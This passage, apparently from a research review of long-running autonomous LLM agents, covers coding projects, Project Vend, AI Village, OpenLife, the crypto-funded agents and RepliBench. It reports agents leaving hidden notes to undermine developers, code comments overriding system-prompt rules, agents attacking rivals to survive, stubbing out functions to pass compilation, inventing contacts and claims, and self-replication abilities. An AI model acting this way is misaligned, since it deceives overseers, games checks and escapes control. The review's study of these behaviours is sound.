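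Other people can also write text that changes an agent's behaviour. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and then 12 programming requests. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. Their effect depended on whether they agreed with values the models had learned in training. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it rarely broke the rule.

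Trained tendencies can therefore work for or against an agent's owner. They preserved safety norms after Chen's compactions, but in this experiment they helped a stranger's comments override a written instruction. They also aren't completely dependable, since another model, Grok Code Fast 1, gave up a privacy rule under pressure. Saebo and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's behaviour only at the start of a job isn't enough, because violations can appear gradually, and that anyone who can edit the code could exploit this.

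Copying important instructions into every call protects them against accidental loss, but it also preserves any bad instruction that gets onto the list. A harness therefore has to track who wrote each line as well as its content. An agent may also write misleading text deliberately. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found an early version of the model leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself in an attempt to undermine its developers' intentions.

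### Agents without a task

If an agent has no assigned goal, whatever it pursues must come from its training or its set-up. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a continuous loop, three times each, for ten cycles each time. The system prompt told the agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want." At the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note to itself, and the harness immediately called it again with that note and its earlier history. The agent could also save and search memories, and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when asked.

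Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 designed a new search algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program to test it, and spent the last cycle finding bugs by reading the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first, so it revised the experiment. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after all its planks have been replaced.

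The set-up probably produced much of this. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and existing in cycles, and told it to choose what to explore. The agent could not browse the web, run code or act on anything outside the loop, so its own situation was one of the few subjects readily available to it. The operator also told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate. Without the mentions of cycles and exploration, there might have been much less introspection. Instructions seem to have mattered in OpenLife as well, where unprompted activity rose after the researchers changed them.

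The differences between models are harder to explain this way, because they all received the same prompt. OpenAI's models produced projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider's settings made the models' output less random, which would make repeated runs more alike, but Grok 4 had one of the least random settings and showed each pattern once. Three runs per model can suggest a tendency but are too few to measure it.

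The agents kept their projects going for ten cycles, but each new cycle included the history of the earlier ones, so this is weak evidence about whether a goal can last through a handoff. No agent tried to continue beyond its session or asked for greater abilities. They had no tools for extending the run themselves, but they could have asked the operator for more time.

### Survival and the poison zone

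Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a computer model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Moving uses two units of energy, staying still uses one, and finding food adds 50. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

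In the experiment most relevant to goals, the researchers told each agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed a poison zone in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent entering the zone would "die soon".

| Model | Followed the instruction, safe path | Followed the instruction, poison zone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
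| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. With so few trials, a single model's result is weak evidence, but three models falling from 100% to 33% is unlikely to be due to chance. The three models that kept going every time are stronger models, so the result gives little reason to expect that better models will abandon their tasks to survive.

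An agent may refuse to enter the poison zone because it expects to die before it reaches the treasure, not because it values its life above its task. A clearer test would guarantee that the agent would collect the treasure and die immediately afterwards.

Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and both Gemini models in 50%. GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. These results don't fit the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive.

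The models may have been acting out a familiar story. Stories about starving rivals are common in the text that models learn from, and one agent announced its attack with "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Adding a sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that the original behaviour reflected a real survival instinct, since it faded when the prompt described the situation as a game. But a model that continues whatever story it is given would also change its behaviour when the story changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence, so neither explanation fits every model well.

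The two accounts overlap, because Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing. An agent that acts out such a story with access to a real bank account could do real harm. The two accounts differ on how well the result predicts behaviour elsewhere. If one sentence can remove most of the attacks, the same model may not act to survive when the threat is an unpaid server bill instead of starvation on a grid.

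### Continuing, keeping a goal and protecting the loop

A loop can continue after its goal changes. The inbox agent kept working after compaction, but it deleted emails that its user had asked it only to list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its original goal through 64 quarters of pursuing another one, but it did nothing to secure its next call, because the harness made every call. Keeping a goal is also different from acting to protect the loop. GPT-4o usually avoided the poison instead of completing its task, while GPT-4.1 carried out the task even though this sacrificed its survival in the game.

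A log of calls can show that a loop is still running, but not that it still has the same goal. To check the goal, researchers have to compare the agent's actions with the original instruction, as Arike and colleagues did, because the agent's latest notes may have drifted along with its behaviour. To show that an agent protects its own continuation, they need a case where continuing no longer serves the task. For example, if the menu agent's owner tells it that the business is closing and no more menus will come, it has no reason to renew the server rental unless it is also trying to stay online.

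## What agents have done in real work lasting days or weeks

In most experiments, researchers choose the job and end the run after minutes or hours. A few companies and projects have described agents doing real work for days or weeks, such as writing software that people now use or serving paying customers. These accounts are good evidence that an agent can continue a long job through many fresh starts, but weaker evidence about why it succeeded, because nobody repeated the same job without the notes or without the supervisor.

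Two of the best-documented cases are programming jobs with a clear finish, and two are open-ended.

| | C compiler | Bun port | Project Vend | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days | A month, then several more | April to December 2025, in goals of 20 to 80 hours |
| Agents | 16 at a time, nearly 2,000 sessions | Up to 64 at a time, about 50 workflows | One, later three | 4, later 11 |
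| Cost of model calls | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| State store | Code repository, progress files, task claims | Code repository, two guide files, lists of errors | Notes, later also customer and stock records | Each agent's memory, documents, a group chat |
| Human help | Wrote the tests and the loop | Watched the agents and rewrote their instructions | Stocked shelves, approved purchases, settled disputes | Set goals, gave advice at first, stepped in when agents got stuck |
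| Outcome | Builds Linux, but can't replace an ordinary compiler | In use, with 19 known new bugs, since fixed | Lost money at first, later mostly profitable | Small public successes, many false claims |

### A C compiler written in nearly 2,000 sessions

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. He wanted it to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the job took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

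The harness was a version of Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" loop, with no end condition. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. Each session began in a fresh container with an empty transcript. One agent accidentally shut down the program running its loop, and the loop never restarted.

The agents saved whatever they needed to keep in a shared repository managed by git, software that records every version of the code and combines changes from different contributors. Carlini instructed them to update progress files often for use in the next session. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of the approaches that had failed.

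The agents also used the repository to divide up the work, since they had no manager and no other way to communicate. To claim a task, such as working on if-statements, an agent added a small text file named after it to a folder called current_tasks. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to pick another. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The changes often conflicted, but Claude could reconcile them.

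An agent found its next task by running the tests and picking a failure to fix. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, watched for the mistakes Claude was making and wrote new tests to catch them.

He also adapted the tests to Claude's limited context window and lack of a sense of time. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the details in a file, with the word "ERROR" and the reason on the same line so that a search would find both. Claude would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he included a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered everything.

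Progress stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then they had worked on separate failing tests or small programs. The kernel was a single large job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved one of those files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let the agents find different bugs.

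A second stall, near the end of the project, was harder to overcome. New features and fixes kept breaking parts that had worked. Carlini added stricter automatic checks, but he only partly succeeded in removing the compiler's remaining weaknesses. On ordinary PC processors, for example, Linux starts in an old mode that limits the code to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Even with every optimisation switched on, Claude's compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with none.

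The result was still a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux for three families of processor and pass 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who is outside Anthropic and known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, describes him as generally impressed.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Saving files between sessions was therefore not enough without a more capable model, although the harness may also have improved between attempts.

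### Bun's move to a new language

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic acquired it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the translation took 11 days from start to merge. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

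Before any agent wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude saved the conclusions in a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and put the answers in a table. Every later agent worked from the guide and the table, so dozens of them could make the same choice in the same situation without consulting one another. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

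The work then went through about 50 workflows, each a loop for one kind of task. Typically one agent wrote the code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent made the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and at that point none of the translated code worked. The first attempt to compile it produced about 16,000 errors, which the harness saved to files and divided among 64 agents as jobs.

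The next step was to run Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the code.

Sumner spent most of those 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the loops when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began running git commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved work, so he banned those commands. Later, agents told to make everything compile got rid of the errors by replacing the failing functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Because he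 corrected the instructions rather than the code, each correction applied to every later session.

The new version introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and one of them came from a failed handoff. An agent had not worked out how big a block of memory should be, so it entered a small number and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. No later session acted on the comment, and a million checks did not catch the mistake. As a result, the number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit.

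Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that the public releases had not yet reached, which supports the claim that it switched. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year for the rewrite is harder to check, and he works for the company that sells the model.

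### Tests as a substitute for memory

Both programming jobs needed a repository to last more than one session, but the notes in it may have mattered less than the tests. Even if the previous agent had written nothing down, an agent in a new session could find out what remained to be done by compiling the program and running the tests. In the earlier notation, the agent could get much of the information it lacked from wₜ, the results of its actions, so that information did not have to be in rₜ, the text loaded from the store.

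Tests also limit the damage from an incorrect note. If an agent writes "parser finished" when the parser is broken, the next test run shows that it is broken. In both projects, agents could also check their work against an existing program, comparing the new compiler with GCC and the new Bun with the old one. Few long jobs have either tests or a working program to compare against.

Carlini's account supports this reading, because a new test rather than better notes got the agents past the kernel. In the Bun port, the guide files probably helped more, because they recorded choices that a test can't reveal, such as which of two correct translations to use throughout.

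A researcher could separate the effect of the notes from that of the tests by rerunning Carlini's loop and deleting the notes after every session, while keeping the code and the tests. If the compiler turned out nearly as good, the notes contributed little. A second run could keep the notes and hide the tests. Neither Carlini nor Sumner tried this, and few others will because the runs are so expensive.

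A test suite protects a project only if the agents don't change the tests. In the earlier library example, the agent changed both the 1907 rule and the one test that would have caught the mistake. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted in the Bun port, and he checked by hand that they were running.

### A shop with real customers

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Al-Sibai describes this first phase of Project Vend as a month-long trial. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. According to Anthropic, it needed a tool for keeping notes, such as its cash balance, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the context window. People from Andon Labs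 restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It also didn't keep to its decisions. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have lost the decision from its notes, or remembered it and given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic says memory was a substantial problem in this phase, but also suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please.

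Claudius's notes also recorded a meeting that never happened. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then wrote a note saying it had met with Anthropic's security team and learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. The false note seems to have helped, but this was luck, because Claudius had no way to choose false records that would help.

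In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a customer database, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser and a tool for setting reminders. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

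Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. A procedure applies the lesson of an old mistake in every later session, while a note about the mistake helps only if the agent finds it and takes it seriously. But the model, the tools and the rules all changed during the trial, and the staff grew tired of asking for discounts, so the profits can't be credited to any single change.

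Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. The reviewers in the Bun port also ran on the same model as the writers, but their job was narrower, they did not see the writers' reasoning, and a compiler and a test suite checked the code too.

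Claudius remained easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. It offered another employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to act as a security guard. After someone claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the manager, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive. The project's human overseers had to reverse this.

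People also had to make every purchase, because Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay. The shop was profitable at times, but its income did not pay for Claudius's model calls, so Project Vend did not test whether an agent can cover its own running costs.

### Nine months in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, an internet connection and a memory that lasts from one goal to the next, and they share a group chat. In 2025 the agents worked only on weekdays, at first for two hours a day and later for four or more. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews 16 goals attempted by 19 models.

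With advice from human visitors in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park to hear a story the agents had written. After the organisers closed the chat to visitors, agents recruited 39 people for an experiment and gained 98 subscribers for a blog in a week. Tekofsky calls these later results almost fully autonomous, though many of the customers and readers already followed the project. The experiment also had no control condition, so its result would have meant little.

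False information spread through the shared chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. An agent working alone wastes only its own time when it makes up a list, but a mistake in a shared record reaches everyone who reads it. When several agents repeat the mistake, it looks independently confirmed.

An agent's own memory could also keep it stuck. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, attributed the failures to faulty software and recorded these supposed faults in its memory, which led it to expect the next misclick to be a fault too. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale, and at one point published a plea for help. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same. The Village can't test this because it runs only one copy of each model,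 with one history.

Later models did better. o3 often abandoned its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 did not, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. For one goal, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced 8. These comparisons are informal, since the models also differed in how long they had been in the Village and what their memories contained.

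Late-2025 agents still tended to become less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects, but only dozens reached a real address. Most of the emails contained invented claims, for example about partnerships with charities. A more capable model also does not guarantee a better result when the goal depends on other people. In May 2026, AI Village published a post titled "More capable AI, less money raised".

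### Why typical runs are so much shorter

Most agents run for far less time than any of these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts on a request until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly.

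Part of the difference comes from what people count. Carlini's two weeks consisted of nearly 2,000 sessions, which averaged less than three hours each even if all 16 agents ran day and night. The project could run for that long because a script started each new session and a repository held the work. Anthropic's figures cover interactive use, so they probably leave out loops like Carlini's, in which no person is present to send a message.

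Most requests are also small, and on larger ones the agent often stops by itself. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped to consult the user, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In Carlini's loop, Claude had nobody to ask. Running without a user to consult lengthens the run, but the agent has to make each choice alone, and a wrong choice may stay in the code until a test fails.

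Users' habits matter as well. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every action. The longest turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

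Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that METR credited Claude Opus 4.5 with tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that METR's measure isn't directly comparable with its own because METR counts human working time. A failure in METR's tests has no consequences, whereas a user whose agent is changing a live website has good reason to stop it sooner. Anthropic's data end in early 2026 and come from a single company, so they are little evidence about more recent always-on products.

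Long runs that succeed are also more likely to be published. If a hundred teams leave agents running for two weeks and only the five with the best results write about it, readers will expect too much. This affects the two programming cases most, because Project Vend and the AI Village published their failures at length, and anyone can read the Village's logs.

Even candid accounts give little idea of how much human work a project needed. Sumner's $165,000 covers model calls but not his own time, and Carlini describes his improvements to the tests without saying how many hours they took. Anthropic says its shop needed a great deal of human support but doesn't say how often people intervened. It does count human interventions in its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the average per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The same figure for a two-week run would make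 it much easier to judge how much of the work the agents did themselves.

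## Tests and trials of agents that must support themselves

Anthropic's shop agent, Claudius, never had to pay for its own model calls. In a few other trials, an agent pays its running costs from a limited balance and must earn more before the money runs out. These trials are small and messy, and some of the information about them comes from their promoters. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has taken a more controlled approach by measuring the separate abilities an agent would need to copy itself onto new machines.

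### Six agents and a $600 balance

OpenLife is the best-documented trial. Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, without assigning them a task. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma 4, a smaller model that ran locally. The agents posted on X, kept websites, and talked to people and to one another on Discord.

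A recurring timer, called a heartbeat, woke each agent. The researchers set the interval at first and later let the agents change it, which made the loops self-scheduling. At each waking, the harness loaded short files the agent had written about who it was and how to act. The agent could rewrite these files, so each session could influence what the next one read. One agent's five-minute heartbeat had wasted most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

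Longer-term memories went into a graph of short statements. A model used the meaning of two statements to judge whether they were related, how, and how strongly. The graph could therefore link a submission to its later rejection even if the two shared few words. After ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph had 2,690 statements and other items, with 10,210 links between them.

In a test with 12 questions, answers from the graph scored slightly higher for relevance than answers from a method that showed the model an index of the whole memory (2.53 out of 3, compared with 2.36). That difference could easily be chance. But the graph used 721 tokens per question, compared with 20,226 for the index, which matters to an agent with a fixed budget.

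The starting balance was $600, and running out of money counted as death.

### Twelve weeks to the first sale

No agent earned enough to keep going before the balance ran out. Under the trial's own rule, the agents should then have died. Instead, from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day, and the agents became less active. (Masumori and colleagues don't specify whether the two sums were for each agent or for all six.)

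The threat of death therefore depended on the researchers' willingness to carry it out. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a blockchain's rules deducted a fee in each of 168 cycles. But that agent was a neural network with only 416 weights, not a language model, and the test covered only its spending.

The first money an OpenLife agent earned by itself came from a book. Around day 79, the agent sami collected its own essays under the title *Living AI: 20 Essays* and put them on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, and sami noticed about a day later. To replace its $15 daily allowance, sami would have needed to sell three copies a day, before any payment fees. One sale in about six days comes to roughly 83 cents a day, though a single sale is far too little data to estimate an average.

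Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents' software, which was not yet good enough at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and partly to the internet, which gives agents almost no way to earn money. Many sites require a phone number or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The agents' mass posting got little response, and somebody once dismissed it as "slop". One cluster of memories in sami's graph is labeled "Monetization Dead Ends".

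The agents were also easy to mislead. One called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. This caused no serious harm, but the same mistake could empty an agent's account. The agents later began recording how far they trusted each contact. When one discovered that a marketplace for small jobs was a scam, it warned the others.

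Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but Anthropic's shop suggests that both matter. People gave Claudius a storefront, customers and someone to make its purchases, which removed most of the external barriers, yet it still lost money until it had a better model and better tools. Researchers could compare the two causes in OpenLife by giving half the agents verified accounts and a working payment service. If those agents earned no more than the others, the main problem would be the agents themselves. Masumori and colleagues suggest addressing the internal problem by having one layer of the software choose goals and pass concrete tasks to another, since models are much better at solving problems they are given.

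Freelance work might not have kept the agents running either. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from freelance projects, on which even leading agents had success rates as low as 2.5%. At that rate, the fee for each accepted project would have to cover the cost of 40 attempts. Newer models may do better, but an agent would still have to find clients.

People opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to the code under human supervision and wasn't expected to support itself. Another part of the software could write missing scripts, but it asked a person for anything it couldn't build.

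### The change of instructions in late April

At first the agents did little except reply to messages. The researchers counted a Discord message as a reaction if somebody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Spontaneous activity stayed low until late April, when the researchers changed the agents' instructions, and then climbed steeply.

Besides the clause against self-preservation, OpenClaw's default instructions described the agent as a personal assistant and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. Masumori and colleagues removed all of this, told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the transcript labels from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". The researchers accept that the new instructions plausibly caused much of the rise in activity, and that they can't cleanly separate this effect from behaviour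 that emerged without prompting.

Even this does not show which change mattered. An agent that no longer has an instruction to stay silent will probably post more, whether or not it has any interest in surviving. The new identity could also have had a large effect. In Masumori and Ikegami's survival simulation, one added sentence stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks. The researchers could separate these effects by running agents with the same model and budget and changing one instruction at a time.

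The measure also has a weakness, because it depends on how recently another agent posted. If sami posts an essay that nobody asked for, it counts as a reaction when another agent said hello ten minutes earlier, but as spontaneous when the channel has been quiet. After the allowance began, the agents sent fewer messages, which left more quiet periods. The share of spontaneous messages could therefore have stayed high even if the agents had no more initiative than before.

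The old instructions, in place for the agents' first month, also told them not to pursue "resource acquisition", which could discourage them from trying to support themselves. A clearer test of whether they could earn enough started only in late April, about two weeks before the researchers intervened.

The researchers also made the results harder to interpret by adding tools and processes throughout the trial, often at the agents' request. They left the description of the experiment out of the prompts but didn't hide it, and several agents learned about the research and discussed it. The agents may therefore have written some things about themselves because they had read that they were an experiment in artificial life.

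The agents' unprompted writing also became easier to tell apart, from almost no difference in early April to a peak in mid-May, while their Discord conversations stayed similar. Differences between the models can't easily explain this rise, so the agents' separate memories and files may have contributed. Comparing sami and uro would be a better test, because both ran on Claude and the model couldn't explain any difference between them.

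These problems weaken any claim that a wish to survive emerged by itself, but they weaken the finding about money much less. Nearly everything the researchers changed should have made it easier for the agents to support themselves, and the agents still didn't come close. Masumori and colleagues say that the agents do not yet sustain themselves and that their outside income is negligible, and they do not claim to have created artificial life. The trial shows that current agents can keep a store running for weeks and use it for projects that nobody assigned, such as the book, which collected essays sami had written earlier.

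Masumori and colleagues report that no agent tried to seize resources or escape its restrictions. They don't offer this as a guarantee of safety, because people controlled the money, watched the agents and could stop any of them.

### Agents that live on speculation

Other agents have had far more money than sami, but not from customers. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched on 25 December 2024. Each agent creates its own *memecoin*, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on attention, and promotes it on X. The agent uses its funds to rent the computers it runs on. If its coin's total market value reaches $500,000, the software creates offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent has to destroy itself.

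The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone. The original had a wallet balance of $114,072, and its coin had a market value of $1.1 million. The market value is a poor guide to what the agent can spend, because it is the latest price times the number of coins, and the price would collapse if the agent tried to sell a large share. The wallet balance is a better guide, and if it held its value, it could pay OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day for more than 20 years.

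An agent can apparently cover its costs, at least for some months, but the buyers were mostly betting that somebody else would pay more for the coin later. Speculators put large sums into the coins of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as they launched, before either agent had done much to earn the money. Hu and Rong conclude that public attention can matter more to an agent's early prospects than the rules its makers gave it.

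Agents also died because of the same market. Traders and automated programs watched the parent's public wallet and bought each new coin as soon as it appeared, which left little money for the offspring. A hasty patch spread the parent's funds over seven candidate coins and kept the one these buyers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair. A later version tried coins one at a time and abandoned any with suspicious buying. Strangers could also influence the agent, because it saved every reply and mention it received and drew on them later.

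Spore.fun's agents run inside *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor where even the machine's owner can't read or alter the program. This protects an agent's wallet keys, but the owner can still switch the machine off. The agents rented this hardware through Phala, whose team had launched the experiment. Qu and colleagues add that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of money, usually a memecoin, so one change in a platform's rules could end them.

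Hu and Rong report that Terminal of Truths, a chatbot by the researcher Andy Ayrey, asked the investor Marc Andreessen for funding and received $50,000 in Bitcoin. That could have paid for a great many model calls, but one wealthy person's interest isn't a dependable income. GOAT, a memecoin connected with the chatbot, attracted speculators and later reached a market value of $1 billion, which the chatbot could not spend.

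### Automaton and its missing accounts

Automaton, created by Sigil Wen, is open-source software that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, lets it buy computing power and model calls, and leaves it to find work. His company, Conway Research, states the rule in *automaton*: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent that earns enough can create another and give it starting money. Automaton got a lot of attention in February 2026, but its makers have published relatively little about its finances.

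Within days, people had registered more than 18,000 agents, as Nancy (2026) reported in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment a dangerous game?* Registration is not evidence that an agent made money or even ran for long. Supporters also launched a coin named after the project, and the coin's market value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. Buyers were betting on the idea, so that value doesn't count as revenue from the agents' work.

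The clearest financial detail, however, indicates that Wen, the agents' maker, was then paying at least part of the bill. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, and the agents used them up within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. One of those payments, split equally among all 18,000 agents, would have given each less than six cents, enough for one or two wake-ups at OpenLife's prices. Wen also announced that he had bought more servers.

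Wen was vague about which agents made a profit and how. He said that successful agents, like traders, had no reason to reveal their methods. Neither TBPN Digest nor Nancy gives an audited figure for what the agents earned or spent, so their accounts can't show whether any agent broke even. Some of the agents traded on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and a few successes there could be luck. If 18,000 agents each made ten even bets at random, about 18 would win all ten. An audit would therefore have to include the agents that lost everything.

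The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval but doesn't make it autonomous, because administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar criticism of Automaton. Most such agents rely on models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which weakens the claim that they are independent.

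### Tests of the abilities needed for self-replication

An agent that pays its bills can stay on one machine, but it will need another if its host closes the account. The AI Security Institute's benchmark RepliBench tests whether models have the abilities needed to move and keep a copy running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining model weights and computing power, copying the model onto the new machine, and keeping access afterwards.

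The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. The strongest models did best on the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to maintain access to those machines.

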